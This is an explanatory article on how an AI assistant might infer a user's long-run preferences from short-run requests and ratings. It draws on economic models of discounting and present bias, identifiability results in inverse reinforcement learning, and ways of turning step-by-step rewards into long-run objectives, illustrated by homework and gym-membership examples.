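# Inferring a user's long-run preferences from short-run choices and feedback to an AI assistant

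## What does it mean for a user to be short-sighted, and why does it matter to an assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and plans and carries out tasks for its user. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect people to use assistants for long-term plans and life goals as well as for errands. To help with such plans, an assistant needs a reasonable picture of what its user wants. But most of its evidence comes from the moment of use, such as what the user asks for, which of two replies they pick, and whether they press the thumbs-up button. The outcomes the user cares about may be months or years away. For decades before anyone built such an assistant, economists studied how choices in the moment relate to long-run preferences, and much of the vocabulary below is theirs.

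A hypothetical student has a mathematics exam in June. Every evening she pastes her homework into an assistant and asks for the finished solutions. She gets correct solutions within seconds and rates them highly, but she fails the exam. Such a case is plausible, because *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that high-school students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" in practice sessions and then did worse on their own. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives the figures as a 48% gain in practice and a 17% loss in the unassisted exam.

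Four things that sound alike differ in her case. Her *choices* were to ask for solutions when she could have asked for hints. Her *ratings* are how she judged each reply as she read it. Her *short-run utility* is how good each evening was for her, leaving out its later consequences. Each evening was good in this sense because the homework was done and she had time for her friends. Her *long-run preferences* rank whole courses of events, so they compare easy evenings followed by a failed examination with harder evenings followed by a pass.

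The replies were good answers to the request she made, and nothing in the story makes her ratings dishonest or inaccurate. The thumbs-up may be an excellent measure of her short-run utility, and it misleads only when someone reads it as a judgment about June. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, calls current AI systems "short-sighted collaborators" for this sort of reason, since their developers optimise them for instant and complete answers.

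### Impatience, temptation and failure to foresee

A user is short-sighted, or myopic, when their choices give later consequences little or no weight. This definition does not specify the cause, but what an observer can infer from the choices depends on the cause.

The student may be impatient. She knows that the examination is coming and has a fair idea how she will do, but she prefers the free evenings anyway, and she would say so in either January or May. Her choices are then decent evidence of her long-run preferences, because she gives little weight to what happens in June even when she ranks whole courses of events. An assistant that held back the solutions would be replacing her priorities with those of its developers, even though an observer might think her foolish.

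Or she gives in to temptation. On Sunday she resolves to do the problems herself. On Monday at nine, with the problems in front of her, she asks for the solutions, and on Tuesday she regrets it. Monday's choice is now poor evidence of what she values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the point with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit: a model might predict his behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values, because it mistakes a systematic lapse for a taste. Better evidence about the student lies in Sunday's resolution, in Tuesday's regret, and in anything she does to keep Monday's self away from the solutions. If she had asked on Sunday for an assistant that gives only hints, honouring the request on Monday would be a service to her. (Such assistants exist. In the experiment by Bastani and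 colleagues, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports, students with a hints-only version matched the test scores of those who had practised unaided.)

The remaining possibility is that she does not expect to fail. She believes that reading a solution teaches as much as producing one, and if that were true, her evenings would be well spent. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) compares this kind of error to that of a driver who thinks a pothole is small and realises too late that it is large. The driver's mistake does not show that he was indifferent to the impact because it was in the future. Similarly, the student's choice reveals something about her preferences only when her false belief is taken into account. The natural remedy is to tell her that reading a solution teaches less than producing one.

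A choice alone is usually not enough to tell these causes apart. Evans and his co-authors describe a diner who takes the longer of two routes to a vegetarian cafe. She may like the cafe best and be avoiding the short route because it passes a doughnut shop where she knows she would stop. Or she may have set out for a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing that it was closed. Both explanations fit the route she took, but they imply different favourite restaurants.

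### States, policies and rewards

Machine-learning researchers describe such cases with a few terms. A *state* is the situation in which someone chooses, including every detail that affects what happens next. The student's state includes the unsolved problem, the weeks left until June and how much algebra she knows. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each available action. The student's policy is roughly "when faced with homework, ask for the solution". A *reward function* assigns each step a number for how good that step is in itself, so it corresponds to short-run utility. The value of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a weight that depends on how far in the future it is.

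Short-sightedness can come from those weights without any change in the rewards. To infer rewards from choices, an observer therefore needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule for which policy follows from which reward function. The observer infers preferences by running that rule in reverse, so the inferred preferences will be wrong if the rule is wrong.

A *reward model* predicts how a person would judge a new reply. Developers train it on many ratings like the student's thumbs-up, or on people's comparisons of replies, and then use its predictions to train the assistant. Despite the similar name, it is different from the student's reward function, which is a description of her.

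### Discount functions and time inconsistency

The *discount function* d(t) is the weight on a reward t steps ahead, with d(0) = 1 so an immediate reward counts in full. Three forms of d(t) are common in the literature.

*Exponential* discounting sets d(t) = g^t, for some g between 0 and 1. With g = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its size if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. Each extra step of delay reduces the reward's weight by the same fraction, however long the delay already is.

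*Hyperbolic* discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a more short-sighted chooser. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay halves a reward's value, while moving a reward from the 30th step to the 31st reduces its value by about 3%.

*Present bias* is a simpler way to get a similar effect. *Doing It Now or Later*, by O'Donoghue and Rabin, adopts the beta-delta model from earlier economists. In this model, the present has weight 1 and everything t steps later has weight βδ^t. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting. When the factor β is below 1, it reduces the weight of everything in the future by the same proportion, however far away it is.

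Hyperbolic and present-biased weights make people reverse their choices as the earlier option draws near. Someone with k = 1, counting in days, takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since tomorrow's sum counts for only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but on the 30th day switches and takes the $100. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with work. Asked on 1 February, almost everyone would choose seven hours of an unpleasant task on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, most people are inclined to put it off. The beta-delta model reproduces this reversal. In February β shrinks both options alike, but on 1 April it shrinks only the later one, so (with δ = 1) anyone whose β is below 7/8 postpones the task.

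A person is *time-inconsistent* if they prefer one plan now but will predictably prefer another when the time to act comes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will always confirm it only if their discount function d(t), the weight they give to a reward t days away, is exponential. As a day passes, the weights on two rewards a week apart change from d(t) and d(t + 7) to d(t − 1) and d(t + 6). The person's preference between the rewards is guaranteed not to reverse only if the ratio between the weights stays the same, and only exponential functions keep that ratio constant for every t.

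The proof assumes that weights depend on delay. Strotz excludes the case of someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, since that weight depends on the date itself and does not change as the date approaches.

A user can be consistent and still be very impatient. A student with g = 0.1 gives next week a tenth of today's weight and the week after a hundredth, which is extremely short-sighted, yet she never reverses a plan. She is the impatient student from the earlier example. Modeling the tempted student, who makes a resolution on Sunday and breaks it on Monday, requires a hyperbolic or present-biased discount function.

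### The gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a worked example of the reversal. A person can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home. If she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

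| Course of events | Value before buying | Value once she has bought |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer possible |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the full plan scores one point higher than going home. After the purchase, she counts the effort of exercising at full weight, while the weight on the benefit has only risen from a third to a half, so going home now scores one point higher. Her preference reversed only because time passed, since her rewards are the same and she has learned nothing new.

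An exponential discounter cannot end up in this position. With these rewards, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start only if g is above about 0.59, and exercising still looks worthwhile after the purchase for any g above about 0.53.

A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour depends on how she deals with her own inconsistency, and Skalse and Abate define three types of chooser. A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. She buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best from each state she reaches and takes its first step, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. She buys the membership and goes home, which she initially ranked as the worst option. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do in each later state and picks the best action given that prediction. She knows she would not exercise, so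 she doesn't buy the membership. An exponential discounter behaves the same way under all three rules.

Real people seem to fall between the naive and the sophisticated chooser. O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, since only someone who expects to be tempted would pay to have fewer options. But they also note that people keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lacked today. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) cites a survey in which the economist DellaVigna summarises several lines of evidence that most people underestimate their own present bias.

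The three gym-goers have the same rewards and the same discount function, but an observer would see a regular, a lapsed member and a person who never joined. The one who never joined looks exactly like somebody who dislikes exercise, which is one reason to doubt that choices alone can show what a person wants.

It is also unclear which judgement counts as hers, because she ranks exercise above going home before buying and below it afterwards. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that welfare comparisons are problematic in principle when a person's preferences at different times conflict. They favour a "long-run perspective", which is what she would now want her whole course of future behaviour to be if she were fully informed. This is a reasonable convention, and the Sunday student would probably accept it, but it does not follow from the arithmetic of discounting.

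### The same curve from different causes

A hyperbolic pattern in someone's choices does not prove temptation. Gabaix and Laibson show that the pattern can also come from perfectly patient people, who value a reward next year as much as the same reward today. The people in their model estimate how good a future event will be by imagining it, and the further away the event, the noisier the picture. A sensible person trusts a noisier picture less and moves the estimate closer to the average for events of that kind. If that average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the typical estimate is the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + αt), the hyperbolic function again, where α is the noise variance per step divided by the variance of the events themselves. With α = 0.1 per week, a perfectly patient student would typically give an examination ten weeks away half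 its proper weight.

These patient people even reverse their preferences as a date approaches, because they see it more clearly. They can be distinguished from impatient people by their other behavior. They don't want to bind themselves in advance, because they don't expect to misbehave, and they discount less when they have more experience or more time to think. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that this kind of discounting carries no normative weight, because it would vanish if people were fully informed.

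Experiments on money support part of this. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value sums such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4% each time, payable at once. The task involved no delay, so neither impatience nor temptation could explain the answers. The answers still showed the hyperbolic pattern, to a similar degree as real choices over time, and fitting the beta-delta model to them gave a β of 0.85, which researchers would ordinarily take as strong evidence of present bias. Enke, Graeber and Oprea also find that experiments which add the same delay to both payments measure present bias without this distortion, so they do not claim that it is an illusion. Their results show only that the shape of a discount curve over money is weak evidence of its cause.

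Gul and Pesendorfer explain the same reversals by assuming that a person's preferences are consistent over time, but that she finds it unpleasant to resist a tempting option while it is available. On their account, the student might benefit from an assistant that did not offer finished solutions, even on evenings when she would have turned them down, because she would not have to resist the temptation.

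These differences matter for a program that is meant to help. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies an app that tries to get a person past a nearby distraction, such as television, to a distant goal, such as finishing a course of physical therapy. At each step the app can do nothing or send a reminder that temporarily makes the person more far-sighted. Without a reminder the person may miss the goal, but needless reminders are annoying, so the app has to estimate how steeply the person discounts the future. In small experiments with simulated people, a cautious exponential approximation did better than the correct hyperbolic model when the app had to learn how its environment worked while running.

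That is encouraging if we can't get the discount function exactly right, but the researchers had told the program that therapy was the goal and television the distraction. The student's assistant has only her requests and ratings to go on, and all of them favour the finished solution.

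## Can choices alone reveal a short-sighted user's long-run preferences?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a model of behaviour to infer rewards from observed choices. Usually many reward functions could have produced the same policy, even with unlimited data. This doesn't matter if the same help would be best under all of them, but for a short-sighted user it often isn't.

Most work in this field assumes that people choose noisily. Under the standard rule, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to e^v, where v is the value they put on it, measured in units of the noise. If one of two options is worth a point more than the other, they pick it about 73% of the time. Adding 5 points to both options multiplies both terms by e^5, which doesn't change the probabilities. Choices within one situation therefore reveal only the differences in value between its options,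 not the amount that all of them share, which is called the *per-situation constant*.

A far-sighted person's earlier choices give some evidence about this constant, because she considers how good a situation will be before she enters it. A user who weighs only the present never considers this, so her choices show how the options in each situation compare but not how good the situation is, however long she is observed.

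### Two hypotheses that fit the same choices

Suppose an assistant can give reply A, which is worth 1 to the user now and leads to situation X, or reply B, which is worth 0 now and leads to situation Y. The user then has two options in each situation. Under the *harmless* hypothesis, the options are worth 3 and 2 in both situations. Under the *harmful* hypothesis, they are worth 3 and 2 in Y, but −2 and −3 in X.

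| | Harmless hypothesis | Costly hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A, reply B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Options in X (after A) | 3, 2 | −2, −3 |
| Options in Y (after B) | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Best total through A | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Best total through B | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

A user who weighs only the present behaves identically in the two columns. She favours A over B by one point, and in X and Y she favours the better option by one point, so she picks her favoured option 73% of the time in every situation. But the reply that is best for her in the long run is A under the harmless hypothesis (4 against 3) and B under the costly one (3 against −1). The only difference between the hypotheses is that the costly one subtracts 5 points from every option in situation X.

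For the student with the June examination, A is the finished solution, and X is the examination hall after a term of copying. Once she is there, she would rather write something than hand in a blank page, and she might prefer this by the same margin whether or not she had prepared. That preference shows nothing about how much she minds being there unprepared. (Comparisons between two replies to the same message leave the same gap.)

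### What a little foresight adds

Most people give the future some weight. Suppose the user gives the next step a tenth of the weight of the present, and the observer knows this. On the harmless hypothesis, A is worth 1 + 0.3 to her and B is worth 0.3, so she favours A by one point and picks it about 73% of the time. On the costly hypothesis, A is worth only 1 − 0.2 and B is still worth 0.3, so she favours A by half a point and picks it about 62% of the time. With enough data, the observer can tell these rates apart and infer which hypothesis is true.

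But he may also have misjudged how much she enjoys A. If A gives her 1.5 tonight under the costly hypothesis, it is worth 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 to her, the same as under the harmless one, so the two hypotheses again fit her choices equally well. In her choices, half a point of extra pleasure tonight offsets five points of harm later, because she weighs the harm at a tenth of its size. Without discounting, A now totals −0.5 and B totals 3.

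Skalse and Abate prove that an observer can never rule out this kind of compensation from choices alone. Given any reward function and any number for each state, one can work backwards from the last states to build a second reward function that shifts the value of every option in a state by that state's number (Theorem 5). A noisy chooser behaves identically under both. Skalse and Abate also prove that two reward functions produce the same choices only if they are related in this way (Theorem 6 for sophisticated choosers, Theorem 7 for naive ones). Unlimited data therefore determines the reward function except for one free number per state.

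Those free numbers don't matter as long as the assistant discounts exactly as the user does. An assistant that also weighted the next step at a tenth would prefer A to B by one point under either hypothesis. The numbers matter when someone plans from the inferred rewards with a different discount function, as serving her long-run preferences would usually require. In the example, if A has a reward of 1.5 but causes harm later, B is better once the weight on the next step exceeds 0.3, whereas if A is harmless, A is better at any weight.

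Skalse and Abate's Theorems 8 and 9 generalize this. Theorem 9 covers any environment in which the chooser's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one non-terminal state. If two discount functions give the next step different weights, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same choices under one discount function and different choices under the other. If the far-sighted planner discounts exponentially, the two reward functions also have different best policies. Theorem 8 requires only that the discount functions differ at some delay that can occur, but it establishes the problem only for some environments. Both results also hold for resolute choosers, for whom Skalse and Abate have no exact counterpart to Theorems 6 and 7.

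Skalse and Abate prove their theorems for *episodic* environments, where every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic discounting needs a limit like this because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity. The assumption fits a school year better than an open-ended relationship with an assistant. Skalse and Abate also assume that the observer knows the behavioural model, including the discount function, the noise level, the type of chooser and where each action leads. A real assistant can only guess at most of these, so its task is harder than it looks under these assumptions.

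However, the theorems guarantee only that a misleading reward function exists. That function may be absurd, and an observer with some other reason to dismiss it can do better.

### Building the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues use restrictions of this kind. In their scenarios, a person walks through a small grid of streets to one of several restaurants. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be tempting now and disappointing a step later. The observer does not know these utilities, which restaurants the person believes are open, how noisy her choices are, how steeply she discounts, or whether she is naive or sophisticated. A program goes through the possible combinations of these unknowns, calculates the probability of the observed walk under each, and multiplies it by a prior probability. This gives a joint distribution over preferences, beliefs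 and biases.

In one scenario, the walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This route was poor whatever she wanted, since an identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. If her beliefs are accurate, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when she passed the shop.

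In a set of three walks, the walker ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, when she takes a detour that keeps her away from the doughnuts. From all three walks, a model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise, while the program of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe.

When Evans and colleagues showed the three walks to 50 participants, 54% (±7 percentage points) thought that she preferred the cafe, which is also compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 participants who had evidence that the walker liked the cafe gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. When participants had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, they cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than time inconsistency, and the program's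 ranking broadly agreed.

This agreement shows that the program makes roughly the same inferences about strangers as people do, but not that those inferences are correct, since nobody knows what the fictional walker wanted. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

Their program can make progress that the theorems seem to rule out because it attaches utility to restaurants. A cafe is worth the same on every visit and by every route, so no arbitrary constant can be added at each street corner. The walkers also give the future some weight, or they would never set out for a distant cafe. An assistant's user is harder to model this way. The consequences of copying homework for a term have no label or fixed payoff, and a developer who assigned them a payoff would be supplying the missing constant himself.

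A known bias can even help the observer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated choosers with eight kinds of irrationality, three of them forms of short-sightedness. They used simulations because experimenters have no independent way to know a real person's reward function. In 20 small random environments, an observer who knew the exact bias tried to identify the true reward function from 64 candidates. With enough data, seven of the eight biases, at their best settings, let the observer do better than with a perfectly rational chooser.

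Chan and colleagues illustrate the reason with driving. On a certain stretch of road, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether she likes high speeds or low ones, so her driving doesn't reveal which she prefers. A short-sighted driver's behavior does reveal her preference, because she starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

Mild short-sightedness helps an observer when it makes people with different preferences act differently, but complete short-sightedness removes those differences in behavior. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, the reward depended only on the state the chooser was leaving, so her immediate reward was the same whichever action she took. If she had ignored the next step entirely, she would have been indifferent between her actions, and the observer would have learned nothing from her choices.

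Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who treated a systematically biased chooser as merely noisy could end up further from the truth than one who ignored her behaviour and kept his prior guess. Assuming the right kind of bias was better than assuming noise, even when the observer got its strength only roughly right. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which bias the user has but can only estimate how strong it is.

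### Can the observer learn the bias from the same choices?

Economists have long known that choices alone do not reveal a person's long-run preferences, even in the simplest case, where the only unknown about their short-sightedness is how steeply they discount the future. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends this result to sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias. Their discounting depends on β, which captures the extra weight on the present, and δ, the ordinary discount factor. For any values of β and δ, exactly one set of utilities produces a given pattern of choices, once the analyst sets the utility of one reference option in each situation to zero. The choices therefore fit every degree of short-sightedness equally well.

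In the example, a user who weighs only the present and gets 1 from reply A favours A by one point. A perfectly patient user who gets 6 from A tonight and finds X five points worse than Y also favours A by one point (6 − 2 against 3). A is the right choice for the patient user, but the wrong one for the short-sighted user if X is equally bad for her.

Fixing the reference option's utility at zero sets the per-situation constants by convention. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that choices identify differences between utilities, not their levels, and that the convention generally affects predictions of what people would do if circumstances changed. They regard finding the true reference utility as an important problem, separate from finding the discount factor.

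Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows nothing about how rational a person is. They split the person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, biases included. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs what the person does. More observation cannot help, since they already assume the observer knows exactly how the person would act in every situation.

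Preferring the simplest pair of rewards and planner does not reliably rule out silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that some silly pairs are very simple. One describes the student as wanting nothing and asking for solutions mechanically. Another describes her as perfectly greedy, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does at each moment. A third gives her the opposite rewards and makes her perfectly bad at pursuing them. Each takes barely more code than a description of her behaviour alone. One can also take any sensible account of her and flip the sign of both the rewards and the planner. The resulting account is about equally simple, but an assistant that relied on it would do the reverse of what she wants.

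The greedy pair, which treats the student as wholly short-sighted, matters most for this topic. It fits her behaviour perfectly, as it would anyone's, so its good fit is no evidence that a user considers only the present.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about silly and sign-flipped pairs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the silly ones. They support this by pointing to how much detail a sensible account would need, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's valuations of chocolate more than of wine. But the sign-flip result alone shows that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a preference from its opposite.

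People judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs, not learned from observation, about what counts as a reasonable goal or a lapse. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that the student is not trying to fail. It is more contentious to assume that her resolution on Sunday reflects her long-run preferences and her request on Monday doesn't, and a record of her requests alone could not show whether that is true. Even asking her does not fully solve the problem, because her answer is another piece of behaviour that someone has to interpret.

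### Other environments and other discount rates

An observer who assumes a behavioural model can reduce the remaining ambiguity by watching the same person under different conditions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish superficial ambiguity, such as the scale of the rewards, from ambiguity that comes from having seen the person in too few environments. An observer who could place the person in any environment would need only a modest number of environments to remove the second kind, and that number grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

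Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that choices in two environments are typically enough to identify a noisy exponential discounter's rewards. The rewards must be the same in both environments, while the discount rate or the consequences of actions must differ in a suitable way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for identifying the rewards from two or three such choosers, including when only their discount rates differ. Choices always leave one degree of freedom in the rewards undetermined.

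In the example, a second environment helps distinguish the hypothesis that A is harmless from the one that A gives 1.5 points of immediate pleasure but does later harm. Suppose the user who weighs the next step at a tenth also takes a course without an examination, where both replies lead to Y. If A is harmless, she still favours it by one point and picks it about 73% of the time. If A is the harmful reply, she now favours it by 1.5 points, because this course has no later harm to offset the extra pleasure, and she picks it about 82% of the time.

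Changing how far ahead she looks can also distinguish the two hypotheses. Moore and colleagues studied a physical-therapy app whose reminders make a person temporarily more far-sighted. If a reminder raised the weight she puts on the next step from 0.1 to 0.5, she would still favour A by one point under the harmless hypothesis, but would favour B by one point under the costly one.

The assumption that rewards stay the same is doubtful for an assistant's user. A student may find mathematics homework more tedious than history homework, or find a reminder irritating, and either could change how rewarding she finds a finished solution. Pooling data from many users with different discount rates would require assuming that they share one reward function, which is implausible when their goals differ.

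The observer also needs the discount rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that more reward functions fit the data when these rates are unknown, although it offers two algorithms for estimating them along with a shared reward function. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that exact transfer of learned rewards to new environments is unrealistic because data is finite, and aims for transfer within a margin of error.

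None of this helps with a user who gives later steps no weight in any environment. She doesn't care where a reply leads, so changing where it leads doesn't change what she picks.

### News that changes only the future

Economists often can't place people in new environments, so they look for an *exclusion restriction*. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes this as a variable that affects what a person expects to receive later but not what she receives now. A textbook's expected resale price, for example, affects only what a student will get when she sells the book. If a higher expected price makes students more willing to buy, the size of the effect indicates how much they value later money.

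Magnac and Thesmar had earlier found a condition under which choices yield a single discount factor. The condition requires the difference in value between two particular sequences of choices to be the same in two different states, and Abbring and Daljord observe that it is hard to say when real circumstances satisfy it. Applied researchers have often cited the result in support of the simpler textbook-style reasoning. Abbring and Daljord prove that this reasoning generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, which may contain more than one. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, only one value is left.

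An assistant could look for events of this sort, such as a teacher announcing in April that the June examination will count for twice as much. Homework is no less dull that evening, so if the student starts asking for hints instead of solutions, the change measures her concern for June. If she doesn't change, she may give June little weight. But this method assumes she knows the effects of her actions. A student who believes that reading a solution teaches as much as producing one wouldn't change either, and the assistant would wrongly classify her as impatient.

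Even a precise estimate of her discounting doesn't determine the reference utilities, so it can't establish how bad it is for her to sit the examination unprepared. Discounting is also harder to estimate when she has present bias. Abbring and colleagues find that, with exclusion restrictions, data can determine the product βδ well while leaving β and δ individually uncertain. The two factors have nearly the same effect on what the analyst observes.

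Two users can have the same product βδ and very different long-run preferences. Here β captures the extra pull of the present, and δ is the discount factor for each step. The product is 0.45 when β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and also when β = 0.9 and δ = 0.5. But if the users plan ahead and leave out β, a reward ten steps later gets 35% of full weight in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

### Choices that bind a later self

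Abbring and colleagues suggest basing identification on preference reversals instead, because these are the defining feature of present bias. They see a potentially more promising source of evidence in people's willingness to restrict their own future options, such as by locking savings away, but they knew of no one who had formally used it to identify this kind of model.

The example suggests why it might work. Suppose the user has β = 0.1 and δ = 1, so she gives everything after the present a tenth of its weight, however far away it is. On Monday she favours A by one point both on the harmless hypothesis and on the costly one with A at 1.5. Suppose she instead chooses on Sunday which reply she will get on Monday. Monday's pleasure is then also in the future, so she discounts it by the same factor as the later harm. On the harmless hypothesis, A is worth 0.1 × 4 to her and B is worth 0.1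 × 3, so she chooses A. On the costly hypothesis, A is worth 0.1 × (−0.5), so she chooses B. Her choice on Sunday therefore shows which reply has the higher long-run total, which her choice on Monday did not.

An assistant can collect this evidence fairly easily. A user who sets it to give only hints for the week is choosing in advance, and the choice has real consequences if the setting is hard to undo. The student's Sunday request is also a choice made in advance, so it deserves more weight than an equally sincere request for solutions on Monday, at least if her problem is temptation.

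A naive user expects to pick hints on Monday anyway, so she sees no point in an offer to block the solutions and may refuse it if accepting takes any effort. Most people underestimate their own present bias, so her refusal is weak evidence that she wants the solutions. The assistant can avoid this problem by asking her on Sunday which reply to give on Monday and then holding to her answer, because naive and sophisticated users with the same rewards, β and δ rank the two replies the same way on Sunday.

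The inference also requires that the commitment has no appeal of its own. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, a student might block the solutions only to avoid the effort of resisting them, without expecting them to harm her in June. A user with a false belief about how people learn has no more reason to bind herself on Sunday than on Monday.

An impatient user who discounts exponentially chooses on Sunday what she would choose on Monday. Her advance choices don't reveal the same constants either, but an assistant that adopts her discount function doesn't need them. A user who gives weight only to the present moment values both Mondays at zero on Sunday. If she would still care, on reflection, about how June turns out, an assistant has to assume that or learn it from something other than her choices.

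## How can short-run utility be turned into a long-run objective?

Even if an assistant has learned how much its user values each step, it still needs an *objective*, a rule for ranking whole courses of events, to plan on her behalf. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to build one from step-by-step rewards, and the gym-goer who discounts hyperbolically is a useful test case. Her rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits a step later and 0 for going home. If she gives the present and the next two steps weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, she favours buying a membership and exercising by one point before she buys, but favours going home by one point afterwards.

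### Changing the weights

The simplest construction ignores her discounting and adds up the rewards, r(0) + r(1) + r(2) + …, with equal weight. Buying the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits totals −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, compared with 0 for going home immediately. Another version discounts slightly, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by g^t, with g just below 1. At g = 0.99, the total is 12.6. Either way, she should exercise, and this stays true after she has bought the membership.

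O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion removes only the present bias. It sets β to 1 in the beta-delta model, so a course of events is worth r(0) + δr(1) + δ²r(2) + … One justification is that the criterion ranks courses of events as a present-biased person would have ranked them a day before they began, when β reduced the value of every step by the same factor.

Over three steps, β = 3/4 and δ = 2/3 give exactly the gym-goer's weights (3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3). With β set to 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16 × 2/3 + 30 × 4/9, or about 1.7. Exercising is still the better choice, but by a much smaller margin than 13.

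Her choices in this example fit both the hyperbolic and the present-biased description, but the two can lead to different objectives. A present-biased person reaches the same judgment whether she considers the story a day or a year before it begins. A hyperbolic discounter becomes more patient the earlier she considers it, until she weighs all the steps almost equally. If the benefit were 20 instead of 30, a hyperbolic gym-goer would favour exercising if she considered it early enough (−1 − 16 + 20 = 3), while a present-biased one would not, however early she considered it (−1 − 10.7 + 8.9 = −2.8). An assistant that assumed the wrong curve could therefore predict all her choices in this example and still give her the wrong advice.

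### Keeping the first plan

An assistant could also keep using the weights she had at the start. The objective is then the sum of d(t)r(t), with t always counted from the same date. This makes the assistant behave like the resolute chooser. The full plan is worth +1 at the start, so she should buy the membership and exercise, and the assistant ignores her change of mind after the purchase.

This approach has the advantage of relying on a judgement that she really made, but its results depend heavily on when she starts using the assistant. If she installs it the day after buying her membership, it preserves her plan to go home. Likewise, if the student first opened her assistant on Monday at nine, with the homework in front of her, it would keep serving the preference she had when she was most tempted.

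With preserved hyperbolic weights, the discount from one day to the next also shrinks over time. On the first day, the next day counts half as much as the current one, but thirty days later, the next day counts 31/32 as much. Two users with identical tastes would therefore get different help if one had installed the assistant a month earlier.

### What every self agrees on

Economists sometimes treat a time-inconsistent person as a series of *temporal selves*, one for each moment. Under the *multi-self Pareto* criterion, one course of events is better than another only if at least one self ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Each self considers only what is still ahead of her.

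The gym-goer's first self ranks exercising (+1) above going home without buying a membership (0), and ranks both above buying one and then going home (−1). The self who has just paid values exercising at −1 and any course that ends at home at 0. The self who reaches the benefits values having exercised at 30 and not having exercised at 0. The criterion doesn't settle whether she should exercise, because one self's objection is enough to block a verdict and the self who has just paid objects. It only rules out buying a membership and then going home, because her first self objects to that and the later ones are indifferent between it and never having bought. A naive gym-goer makes exactly this mistake, so an assistant could use the criterion to warn her before she pays, but it gives the assistant no guidance afterwards.

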